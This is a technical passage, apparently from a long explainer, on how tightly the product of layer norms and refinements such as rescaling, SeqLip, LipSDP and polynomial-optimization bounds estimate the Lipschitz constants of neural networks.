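Biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the true constant because they determine where each neuron is steep. Kuang and colleagues construct networks in which changing only the biases raises the true constant from zero to a large share of the product.

Their ReLU construction has one input, one output and an even number of hidden neurons, say 100. All the input weights are 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Each layer has norm √100 = 10, so the product is 100. If all the biases are equal, neighbouring neurons cancel at every input and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half the neurons switch on at x = −1 and the other half at x = 1. Between those points, the 50 active neurons all have output weights of the same sign, so the slope has size 50. The slope is 0 everywhere else, so the true constant is 50.

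Similar constructions work for tanh and for sine activations. The table gives the results for 100 hidden neurons.

| Activation | Product | Biases that make the neurons cancel | True constant | Biases that separate or align the steep parts | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | all equal | 0 | alternately 1 and −1 | 50 |
| tanh | 100 | equal within each pair | 0 | 1 apart within each pair | at least 29 |
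| sine | 100 | half a period apart | 0 | all zero | 100 |

In the sine network, the product is exact for one set of biases and infinitely too large for another. A formula that uses only the weights must give both networks the same bound, which has to be large enough for the more sensitive one. Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds than the product but have the same limit because, as Kuang and colleagues point out, they also ignore the biases. In a deep network, the excesses at the junctions can multiply together.

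Setting all the biases in a ReLU network to zero never increases its Lipschitz constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* by rescaling the original network f. For any positive r, the function f(rx)/r has the same Lipschitz constant as f. As r grows, the effect of the biases shrinks and the function approaches the network without biases, so that network's constant cannot be larger than that of f. This agrees with the example above, where ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) had constant 1 and adding a bias raised it to 3.

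### Random networks

We can calculate how fast the product and the true constant each grow with depth when the weights are random, as they usually are at the start of training. Dirksen and colleagues study ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and h hidden layers of N neurons each. The hidden layers' weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/N. Multiplying a vector by these weights doubles its squared length on average, and ReLU then removes half, so a layer roughly preserves the length of a typical vector.

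The spectral norm measures how much a matrix stretches the direction it stretches most, rather than a typical one. For a wide square matrix of this kind, the norm is close to 2√2, or about 2.83, by a standard result on random matrices. Each added hidden layer therefore multiplies the product by about 2.83. Dirksen and colleagues use the slightly looser fact that, with high probability, every hidden layer's norm is at most 3.

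The true constant grows far more slowly. For networks without biases that are wide enough, Dirksen and colleagues prove that with high probability it lies within fixed factors of

√(d(1 + ln h)).

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8, but the product by 2.83⁹, or about 11,600. The direction that a random layer stretches most is unrelated to the output of the layers before it. Searching over all inputs for the most favourable masks gains only a factor of √(1 + ln h), which grows slowly.

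*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) had already shown that with one hidden layer the constant is of order √d, with almost no conditions on d or N. For deeper networks, the lower bound was of order √d, but the upper bound contained a factor Cʰ for some fixed number C, so the gap between them grew exponentially with depth. These bounds left open whether the true constant grows as fast with depth as the product does. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (2021), had already ruled out such growth for sufficiently wide networks without biases. Their upper bound was of order √(d ln N), which is not exponential in depth.

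The theorem by Dirksen and colleagues applies only to extremely wide networks. Its upper bound requires N to be at least a fixed multiple of dh⁴(1 + ln h)², and the matching lower bound requires at least a fixed multiple of dh⁶(1 + ln h). With ten hidden layers, the upper bound needs at least 109,000 neurons per layer for every input, and the lower bound needs at least 3.3 million. Practical networks are far narrower, so the theorem does not cover them, though they may well behave the same way.

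The upper bound alone shows that the product overshoots exponentially. The lower bound shows that the slow logarithmic growth is not an artefact of the proof. The lower bound reached this form in a revision dated October 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested the approach and drafted the proof, which the researchers then checked and rewrote.

Random biases weaken the upper bound but do not make it exponential. If the biases are drawn independently from a fixed symmetric distribution without heavy tails or sharp spikes, and the network is wide enough, the true constant is at most of order √d(√h + √(ln N)). The lower bound holds for any biases, since removing them never raises the constant.

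### Trained networks

The theory of random weights does not settle what happens after training, because training could align neighbouring layers and close the gap. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks of different depths, with 20 neurons per layer, on 15,000 points from a randomly generated smooth function of two variables. Because there were only two inputs, they could compute the size of the Jacobian over a fine grid and take the largest value. The last column of the table gives c, the fraction each junction would have to keep to produce the ratio if all junctions kept the same fraction.

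| Layers | Layer-norm product | Grid search | Product divided by grid value | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 0.46 |

The implied c stays close to 0.5 at every depth, so a constant loss per junction describes these networks quite well. Between four and ten layers, the product grew nearly 600-fold, while the grid value grew less than threefold.

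Scaman and Virmaux treat the grid value as the true constant, but it is only a lower bound, because a grid can miss a steep region between its points. This may have happened with the ten-layer network, where the grid found a slope of 17.1. The steepest slope at the data points was 10.04, and simulated annealing, a randomized search for the maximum, found only 5.77. Since both of these searches missed the region the grid found, the grid may have missed an even steeper one. The ratios in the table could therefore be too high. But even if the true constant of the ten-layer network were ten times the grid value, the product would still be more than 100 times too large.

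The evidence is weaker for image networks, which have too many inputs to search on a grid. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits, Scaman and Virmaux compared the product with the steepest slope that simulated annealing found. The product was 174 and the slope 25.5 with four layers, rising to 4.5 million and 107.8 with ten. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that the annealing values are too low, so the true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. They thought the true constant was probably well below this, but left open how far.

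### When the product is exact

Depth alone does not make the product loose. In a chain of single neurons with positive weights, such as ReLU(3 ReLU(2x)), the product equals the true Lipschitz constant at any depth, because every neuron is active when x is positive and each layer has only one direction to stretch.

With more neurons, the product can stay exact if each layer stretches every direction equally. An invertible matrix does this when its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 1. Kuang and colleagues consider a stack of square linear layers, with no activations, that returns its input unchanged. The true constant is 1, and they prove that the product is also 1 if and only if every layer has condition number 1.

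For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the next divides it by 10, and both leave the second coordinate alone. The layer norms are 10 and 1, so their product is 10, although the two layers together return the input unchanged. The first layer stretches most in the direction that the second layer shrinks. Replacing both with layers that return their input unchanged gives the same function and a product of 1.

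The result carries over to ReLU networks with square layers if some small region of inputs activates every neuron at once. In that region all the masks are identity matrices, so the network acts as a stack of linear layers. If each layer has a condition number of 1, the product of the layer norms equals the norm of the layers' combined matrix. Many different sets of weights compute the same or nearly the same function, and their norm products can differ enormously. Rescaling individual neurons can lower the product without changing the function, and training can penalize the product directly.

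## How does the choice of vector norm change the bound?

The bounds so far use Euclidean length, also called the ℓ₂ norm, to measure vectors, but the layer-norm product works in any norm. The two main alternatives are the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute value. Each gives a different operator norm, and so a different product for the same network.

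| Norm | Operator norm of a matrix | W₁ | W₂ | Product | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | largest column sum of absolute values | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ℓ₂ | largest singular value | 2.288 | 1.414 | 3.236 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest row sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The column sums appear because, when the input's ℓ₁ norm is limited to 1, setting a single entry to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the largest output, which is one column of the matrix. When the ℓ∞ norm is limited to 1, every entry can be 1 or −1 at once, and matching those signs to the weights in one row gives the sum of that row's absolute values. Both norms can be computed in a single pass over the matrix, whereas the spectral norm needs an iterative method that may stop before it converges.

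The example network has one output, so only the input norm affects its true constant. In ℓ₁ the constant is the largest absolute entry of any Jacobian, in ℓ₂ the greatest Euclidean length, and in ℓ∞ the largest sum of absolute values. For the Jacobians [2, 0], [−1, −1] and [1, −1], the constant happens to be 2 in all three norms. If W₂ is [1, 1], the constants are 3, 3.162 and 4, and the product of the layer norms equals the true constant in ℓ₁ and ℓ∞.

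### Choosing a norm and converting between norms

The right norm depends on which input changes matter. The ℓ∞ norm suits an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, and the ℓ₁ norm suits one who can change a few inputs a lot, with a limit on the total change. The ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, however it is spread across the inputs. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) describe ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ as the threats that researchers commonly consider, and note that methods developed for one often work poorly for the other.

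Any ℓ₂ bound can be converted to an ℓ∞ bound by multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of input entries. The factor is √d because a vector with d entries, none exceeding 1 in absolute value, has length at most √d. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the factor is 28, so a certificate against changes of length 1.58 covers changes of only about 0.056 in every pixel. In the example network, conversion gives 1.414 × 3.236 = 4.58, compared with 4 from the direct ℓ∞ product.

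The ℓ∞ constant is 28 times the ℓ₂ constant if the output depends equally strongly on every pixel, but the two are equal if it depends on a single pixel. For a network with one output, converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ₂ needs no extra factor. A vector of ℓ₂ length 1 has no entry larger than 1 in magnitude, so any ℓ∞ bound also holds in ℓ₂.

The direct ℓ∞ product can be worse than a converted ℓ₂ product in deep, wide networks, because its row sums grow with the width of the layers. In the random square layers of the previous section, with N neurons and weights of variance 2/N, a typical row sum is about 1.13√N, while the spectral norm stays near 2.83. With 100 neurons, the ℓ∞ norm is about four times the spectral norm. Over three such layers, the ℓ∞ product is about 64 times the ℓ₂ product, which is more than the factor of 28 applied once for converting at the input.

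Wang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ product on trained MNIST networks for the output that scores the digit 8. With one hidden layer of 16 neurons, the product was 578.5. The mask maximum was 175.2, and the steepest gradient among 200,000 random inputs matched it, so 175.2 is the true constant to the precision reported. For an eight-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, the product was 82 million. They proved a bound of 8,327 using a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem, so the product was at least 9,800 times the true constant.

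### Mixed norms

One can also use different norms for a layer's input and output. Against an ℓ∞ threat, one could measure W₁ by the largest ℓ₂ length of its output when every input entry is between −1 and 1, and use spectral norms for the other layers. This mixed norm, written ‖W₁‖∞→₂, is never larger than √d‖W₁‖, so the resulting bound would never be looser than the one from conversion. On the example network, the bound is 2.828 × 1.414 = 4.

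This norm is hard to compute because the longest output comes from a corner of the cube of allowed inputs, and with 784 coordinates the cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. ‖W‖p→q is easy to compute when p = 1, because the input vectors of ℓ₁ norm at most 1 form a shape with only two corners per coordinate. It is also easy when q = ∞, because each row can be maximized separately, and when p = q = 2.

Computing the norm is NP-hard in most other cases. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) credits Rohn with proving this for ∞→1 and Steinberg with extending it to every p > q. For p = q, *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm to arbitrary precision for any rational p except 1 and 2, even if every matrix entry is −1, 0 or 1.

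When p is at least q, known algorithms can approximate the p→q norm within a constant factor if 2 lies between q and p; otherwise, the norm is hard to approximate even very loosely (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018, *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*). The ∞→2 norm can therefore be approximated within a constant factor. Much of the difficulty comes from opposing signs. If a matrix has no negative entries, setting every input to 1 attains its ∞→q norm for any q. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) develops fast approximations for such matrices.

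The input norm also affects how hard the mask maximum is to approximate. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues prove that a semidefinite program overestimates it by a factor of at most 1.783 for ℓ∞ inputs and about 1.25 for ℓ₂ inputs. They warn that ℓp inputs with p below 2 can be much harder, but the mask maximum is easy to compute for ℓ₁ inputs. Each path from an input to the output has a weight equal to the product of the two weights along it. For each input, the positive path weights and the negative path weights are summed separately, and the mask maximum is the largest absolute value among all these sums. In the example network, the paths from the first input have weights 2 and −1, and those from the second have 0 and −1, so the mask maximum is 2.

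### Bounds from absolute values

The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms of a matrix do not depend on the signs of its entries. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to tighten the product. They replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and take one norm at the end:

‖ |Wₙ| · |Wₙ₋₁| · … · |W₁| ‖.

Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over paths from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and activation slopes. The slopes lie between 0 and 1, so replacing the weights with their absolute values and dropping the slopes cannot decrease the total. The resulting path bound is never larger than the layer-norm product in the same norm. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) proved a version for ℓ∞ inputs and one hidden layer. On the example network, the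 path bound is 3 in ℓ₁ and 4 in ℓ∞, equal to the layer-norm product in both cases.

Their second bound recovers some of the cancellation between paths. Write the mask as D = ½I + ½Z, where I is the identity matrix and Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer, the Jacobian is then

½W₂W₁ + ½W₂ZW₁.

The first term contains no mask, so weights of opposite sign can cancel before we take its norm. We bound the second term with the path bound. For the example network, the resulting bound is ½(1 + 3) = 2 in ℓ₁, which is exact, and ½(2 + 4) = 3 in ℓ∞. With more hidden layers, there are the same two options at each junction, multiplying the neighbouring matrices first or taking absolute values first, and the bound averages over every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each hidden layer, so there are about a million with 20 hidden layers.

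Pintore and Després compared these bounds in ℓ∞ on 1,000 small random networks with layer sizes 8, 10, 6 and 3. They also built networks that approximate x² between 0 and 1 by stacking tent-shaped functions, which have a known Lipschitz constant. The table includes two older refinements, one that compares neighbouring layers' singular vectors and one that multiplies layers together before taking norms.

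| Bound | Random networks, average share of the product | x² network, six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 1 | 2,049 |
| Path bound | 0.55 | 7 |
| Norms of multiplied layers (Combettes and Pesquet) | 0.45 | 66.0 |
| Singular-vector bound (Scaman and Virmaux) | 0.33 | 49.2 |
| Averaged path bound | 0.29 | 1.984 |
| Mask maximum | 0.14 | 1.984 |

The averaged path bound equals the true constant for the x² network, but this depends on the formula the network uses for its tent functions. With a different formula for the same tent function, the averaged path bound grew linearly with depth and the other bounds grew exponentially. For networks that approximate the product xy, every bound that could be computed grew exponentially. On the random networks, even the averaged path bound was about twice the mask maximum.

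### Convolutions and pooling

Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so Pintore and Després treat them as ordinary matrices. The ℓ∞ norm of a convolution is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights that feed one output channel, provided the kernel fits inside the image. This avoids the Fourier transforms and padding corrections that spectral norms require.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of an image and is not linear. Pintore and Després rewrite it in two ways. Their explicit approach applies the identity max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b| first along rows and then along columns. Their implicit approach handles a whole window in one step, writing the maximum as the average of two quantities, the sum of all the values and the maximum minus the sum of the others.

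They report that the implicit approach gave far smaller bounds on three MNIST networks. But for a 2 × 2 window, their formulas give the pooling layer an ℓ∞ norm of 4 under both approaches, so the layer-norm products should be equal. The explicit product they report is 2,500 times the implicit one for a network with 5 channels at its first pooling layer and 10 at its second, and 40,000 times for a network with 10 and 20. These ratios are the squares of 5 × 10 and 10 × 20, and they don't change with how strongly training penalized large weights. Pooling works on each channel separately, so the number of channels should not matter, and the difference probably comes from a mistake in the code.

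A norm of 4 for max-pooling is also higher than necessary. If no pixel changes by more than t, the maximum of a window cannot change by more than t, so max-pooling has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. The next table gives the implicit bounds for the network with 5 and 10 channels. The last column is the ℓ∞ product divided by 16 to correct both pooling layers, assuming 2 × 2 windows.

| Weight penalty in training | ℓ₁ product | ℓ₁ averaged path bound | ℓ∞ product | ℓ∞ averaged path bound | ℓ∞ product, pooling corrected |
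|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8,916 | 995 | 392,500 | 33,280 | 24,531 |
| 0.001 | 2,686 | 361 | 84,090 | 10,890 | 5,256 |
| 0.01 | 428 | 102 | 11,510 | 2,294 | 719 |

With the correct constant for pooling, the plain ℓ∞ product is smaller than the averaged path bound in every row. The ℓ₁ results don't need this correction if the pooling windows do not overlap, because the pooling matrix then has an ℓ₁ norm of 1. In ℓ₁, the averaged path bound is four to nine times smaller than the product. The true Lipschitz constants of these networks are unknown.

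### Rescaling neurons

The input and output norms depend on what the bound is for, but the norms of the hidden layers are free. Any norm will do as long as the layers on either side of it use the same one and the activation has constant 1 in it. A convenient family is the weighted norms, which divide each neuron's value by its own positive scale before measuring length. Put the scales of hidden layer k on the diagonal of a matrix Λₖ. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order, so each mask satisfies D = ΛDΛ⁻¹. For three weight matrices, the Jacobian becomes

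J = (W₃Λ₂) D₂ (Λ₂⁻¹W₂Λ₁) D₁ (Λ₁⁻¹W₁).

Taking norms and dropping the masks, as in the original derivation, gives a valid bound for every choice of scales. We can therefore take the smallest, and for n weight matrices

Lip(f) ≤ min ‖WₙΛₙ₋₁‖ · ‖Λₙ₋₁⁻¹Wₙ₋₁Λₙ₋₂‖ · … · ‖Λ₁⁻¹W₁‖,

where the minimum is over all positive diagonal matrices (strictly an infimum, since the best scales may be infinitely large or small). Kuang and colleagues derive this form for any activation with constant 1 that acts on each neuron separately.

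For ReLU, the matrices in the brackets are the weights of another network that computes the same function. Since ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by its scale and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same scale doesn't change the output. Tanh doesn't have this property, so the rescaled weights would compute a different function, but the bound still holds for the original network.

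In the example network, the best scales have squares in the ratio 3 to 2. With scales √3 and √2, the rescaled matrices are

Λ⁻¹W₁ = [[2/√3, 0], [1/√2, 1/√2]] and W₂Λ = [√3, −√2].

Their norms are √2 and √5, so the bound falls from 3.236 to √10 ≈ 3.162. No choice of scales can lower it further. Changing W₂ from [1, −1] to [1, 1] leaves every product of the rescaled norms the same, so the bound must also hold for that network, whose true constant is √10.

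Bad scales can make the product arbitrarily large without changing the function. In a hidden layer with at least two neurons, we can multiply one neuron's outgoing weights by λ and divide its incoming weights by λ. The next matrix then has a column proportional to λ, so its norm grows at least in proportion to λ. The norm of the previous matrix doesn't shrink to zero if at least one of the other neurons' incoming weights is nonzero, because those weights are unchanged. With λ = 1,000 on the first neuron of the example network, the product is about 1,414, although the true constant is still 2.

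In ℓ∞, the best scales can be computed without a search. Each neuron's scale is the sum of the absolute weights of all paths that reach it from the inputs, and any neuron that no path reaches is left out. Every rescaled matrix before the last then has absolute row sums of exactly 1, and the norm of the last one is the path bound. No other scales can do better, because rescaling leaves the path bound unchanged and the product is never below it. In the x² network with six hidden layers, rescaling alone would therefore reduce the ℓ∞ product from 2,049 to 7. The same argument works in ℓ₁, with each neuron's sum taken over the paths from it to the outputs.

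The ℓ₂ norm has no such simple formula, so Kuang and colleagues used a standard numerical optimizer to search for good scales. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each to at least 97% test accuracy on MNIST, then optimized its 200 scales. They compared the result with ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works through the network one layer at a time.

| Method | ℓ₂ bound | Time |
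|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. This result comes from a single small network, so the share could be quite different for others. Kuang and colleagues say the gap between the two methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer (which adjusts the step size for each weight), but they give no figures.

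## What is gained by checking how neighbouring layers' singular vectors align?

SeqLip, a bound by Scaman and Virmaux, tightens the layer-norm product by checking each pair of neighbouring layers separately for misalignment. On their trained networks, SeqLip was between 1.5 and 8 times smaller than the product, but they could only estimate it for the larger networks.

### Splitting the network at its junctions

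The maximum over all masks would account for alignment at every junction at once, but finding it means searching the masks of all layers jointly. A ten-layer network with 20 neurons per hidden layer has 180 hidden neurons, which gives 2¹⁸⁰ possible masks. SeqLip instead runs nine separate searches, one for each hidden layer, each over about a million masks. For three weight matrices, it works as follows.

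1. Factor each matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal, and the columns of U and V are the left and right singular vectors.
2. Substitute these factors into the Jacobian. The outermost factors, U₃ and V₁ᵀ, don't affect the norm, so we can drop them. This leaves Σ₃V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁Σ₁.
3. Write Σ₂ as √Σ₂ · √Σ₂, where √Σ₂ contains the square roots of the singular values, and give one copy to each junction.
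4. Take the norm of each half, and maximize it over that junction's mask alone:

SeqLip = max ‖Σ₃V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂√Σ₂‖ · max ‖√Σ₂V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁Σ₁‖.

With more layers, the singular values of each inner matrix are split between its two neighbours in the same way. The result is an upper bound because choosing each mask separately can only raise the maximum. It also never exceeds the layer-norm product. With three matrices, for example, U, V and D have norm at most 1, so the two halves are at most ‖W₃‖√‖W₂‖ and ‖W₁‖√‖W₂‖, which multiply to ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

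The bound would still be valid if one junction received all of Σ₂. But the other junction would then receive a matrix that stretches every direction equally, so no misalignment could be detected there.

With two weight matrices there is only one junction, so there is nothing to split and SeqLip equals the mask maximum. On the example network it gives 2, the true constant. With three or more matrices, the split can lose some or all of this gain. For example, inserting a layer that multiplies by the identity matrix and applies ReLU again changes neither the example network's function nor its mask maximum. But the two halves are max ‖D₁W₁‖ = 2.288 and max ‖W₂D₂‖ = 1.414, so SeqLip rises to 3.236, the layer-norm product. The identity layer stretches every direction equally, so neither half depends on how W₁ and W₂ align.

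### When the gain is guaranteed

Scaman and Virmaux prove a minimum gain that depends on two things. The first is the alignment a at a junction, the largest size of Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ over all masks, where u and v are again the first singular vectors on either side and the dᵢ are the mask's slopes. The second is how strongly each matrix stretches its other directions. Let r and r′ be the two matrices' ratios of second to first singular value. The junction then multiplies the layer-norm product by at most

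√(a² + (1 − a²)(r + r′) + rr′).

The first term covers a change that uses the most-stretched direction on both sides, the second covers changes that use it on only one side, and the third covers changes that use it on neither.

In the example network, a is 0.602. W₁ has ratio 0.382, and W₂ has ratio 0 because it has only one singular value. The formula gives 0.778, so the theorem guarantees that SeqLip is at most 0.778 × 3.236 = 2.52. Computing SeqLip directly gives 2.

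When both ratios are close to zero, the formula reduces to a. For independent random directions in a wide layer, a tends to the earlier limit of 1/π, so with five layers SeqLip would be about 97 times smaller than the product, which Scaman and Virmaux round to 100. The gain can be larger if u and v have no neurons in common, because a is then 0, so they are too pessimistic in describing a factor of 100 as the best improvement one can hope for.

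The guarantee weakens quickly as the ratios grow. The next table gives the formula's values for a five-layer network in which a = 1/π at every junction and all matrices have the same ratio.

| Second singular value divided by first | Factor per junction | Guaranteed gain over the product, five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
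| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Above a ratio of about 0.41, the factor exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer improves on the product. Weaker alignment barely raises this limit, which is only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 even at a = 0. Large random matrices have a second singular value almost equal to the first, so the theorem guarantees no improvement for most wide networks at the start of training. SeqLip may still be smaller than the product there, but one has to compute it to find out.

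Scaman and Virmaux tested the theorem on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer and random singular vectors. They set the first singular value of every layer to 1 and the others to r, so the product of the layer norms was 1 at any depth. For small r, SeqLip fell with depth almost exactly as expected from the 1/π limit.

### Results on trained networks

The improvement was much smaller for the trained networks. The table covers the synthetic-data and MNIST networks described earlier, and AlexNet. The SeqLip values for the synthetic-data networks come from an exhaustive search over each junction's masks, and the others are estimates.

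| Network | Layer-norm product | SeqLip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 4 layers | 33.04 | 21.47 | 1.5 |
| Synthetic data, 5 layers | 134.4 | 72.87 | 1.8 |
| Synthetic data, 7 layers | 294.6 | 130.2 | 2.3 |
| Synthetic data, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 7.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 335 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 5.4 |
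| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | 6.6 |

The gain grows with depth, as expected, because there is a correction at every junction, but each correction is small. On the synthetic-data networks, SeqLip keeps an average of 80% to 87% of the product per junction, whereas the grid search suggested that the true constant keeps only about half. For the ten-layer network, SeqLip is 144 times the steepest slope found on the grid. Part of this excess comes from treating the junctions separately, and part from masks that no input produces. The experiments don't show how much each contributes, because the mask maximum of these networks is unknown.

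A conference reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper raised the same concern, noting that SeqLip tightens the bound by about one order of magnitude, while the product of layer norms probably overshoots the true constant by much more. Another reviewer worried about the computation needed for a singular value decomposition of every wide layer.

### Why the figures for large networks are only estimates

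Exhaustive search is practical up to about 20 neurons per layer. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) calls it impractical for larger networks. For these, Scaman and Virmaux use Greedy SeqLip, which starts from a mask and repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that increases the junction's norm fastest. The search can stop at a mask that gives a larger norm than all its neighbours but not the largest overall. It then underestimates the junction's norm, and the final estimate may fall below the true constant.

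This can happen even in the example network. If the search starts with slopes of 0.3 for the first neuron and 0.9 for the second, lowering the first slope and raising the second increases the norm fastest. The search ends with only the second neuron on, where the norm is 1.414 and no small change increases it. It would report 1.414 as an upper bound, although the true constant is 2. Starting both slopes at 0.5 leads to the correct mask.

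In Scaman and Virmaux's tests, the search's error was at most 1% wherever they could compute the exact maximum. For the ten-layer synthetic-data network, it found 2,463.36 instead of 2,463.44. But those checks cover only small layers, and Piat, Fadili and colleagues got much worse results with their own implementation in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* (2022).

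Piat and colleagues built ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant is known to be 1. Every layer has norm 1, its most-stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the vectors passed between layers have no negative entries, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The layer-norm product is therefore exact. SeqLip lies between the true constant and the product, so it must also equal 1, and any lower result is an error of the search. A greedy solver rarely returned the correct value, even though switching every neuron on gives it and the researchers had expected these networks to be unusually easy for greedy methods. A genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of candidate masks, came close on small networks but did worse as the number of weights grew.

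For the MNIST networks and AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This amounts to deleting rows and columns from the matrix at each junction, which can lower its norm but never raise it. They computed the singular values by power iteration, which also underestimates.

The AlexNet figures may also rely on the wrong constant for max-pooling. Scaman and Virmaux give max-pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is correct in the Euclidean norm only if the pooling windows do not overlap. AlexNet's 3 × 3 windows move two pixels at a time, so one pixel can be the largest in four windows at once, and each pooling layer has a constant of 2. If the calculation used 1 for all three pooling layers, even the layer-norm product would have to be multiplied by 8 to be a proven bound.

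SeqLip gives a proven upper bound when its search is exact, but not when the search is greedy. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, write that SeqLip does not provide true upper bounds and so cannot certify robustness, which is right only for the greedy version.

### Restoring the guarantee

The singular values that the program drops are the easier problem to fix. If the ratio of the 201st singular value to the first is q for both layers at a junction, restoring the missing rows and columns adds at most 2q + q² to the square of the junction's factor. In the ten-layer MNIST network, the estimated factor averages about 0.83 per junction, which is 0.69 when squared. If q were 0.1, the guaranteed factor would be 0.95, and the gain over nine junctions would fall from 5.4 to about 1.6. If q were above about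 0.15, there would be no guaranteed gain.

The greedy search must be replaced with a method that never underestimates. Each junction has the form of a network with one hidden layer, so any proven upper bound for such networks is suitable. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) provides one with LipSDP, a semidefinite program. The LipSDP-Neuron version assigns each neuron a non-negative weight, and a condition on a single matrix then proves the bound. For the example network, weights of 1 and 2 prove a bound of exactly 2. Equal weights for all neurons can always prove the product of the two norms as a bound, so using the program at every junction would give a result between exact SeqLip and the layer-norm product.

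The LipSDP-Network version, which adds constraints between pairs of neurons, would not restore the guarantee. It assumes that if two neurons' inputs change by the same amount, their outputs do too, which is false if one neuron is on and the other is off. For f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the program can certify any positive bound, however small, even though the function has slope 1 between −1 and 0. Piat and colleagues used this version in their comparison and classed it as a true upper bound.

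LipSDP-Neuron is slow for wide layers. Fazlyab and colleagues report that it took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000, and AlexNet's first layer has well over 100,000. For deep networks, they divide the layers into groups, bound each group and multiply the results. The product is still a guaranteed upper bound, but it ignores alignment wherever two groups meet. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip.

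Later work has mostly replaced SeqLip instead of repairing it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through the network layer by layer and proves that each of its estimates is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the region of inputs that the estimate covers. Latorre and colleagues bound the mask maximum of the whole network without splitting it. They write the Jacobian's norm as the maximum of a polynomial in the slopes, then look for a proof that the polynomial never exceeds some number.

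The earlier function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) shows what such a proof looks like. With slopes s and t, its Jacobian is 3s − 2t, and

3 − (3s − 2t) = 3(1 − s) + 2t.

Both terms on the right are non-negative when the slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian is at most 3. A similar identity shows that it is at least −3, so the mask maximum is at most 3. A linear program can search for such identities, and any identity it finds proves a valid bound. Allowing higher-degree terms makes the bound tighter but the program larger.

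Latorre and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of its weights. For the output that scores the digit 8, with changes measured in ℓ∞, the layer-norm product was 691.5. Their method gave upper bounds of 94.6 with terms of degree 3 and 88.3 with degree 4. The steepest gradient they found by sampling was 84.2, so the second bound is at most 5% too high. The method depends on most weights being zero. Without using that sparsity, it would need about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3, even for an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons.

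## How can the norms of several multiplied layers tighten the bound?

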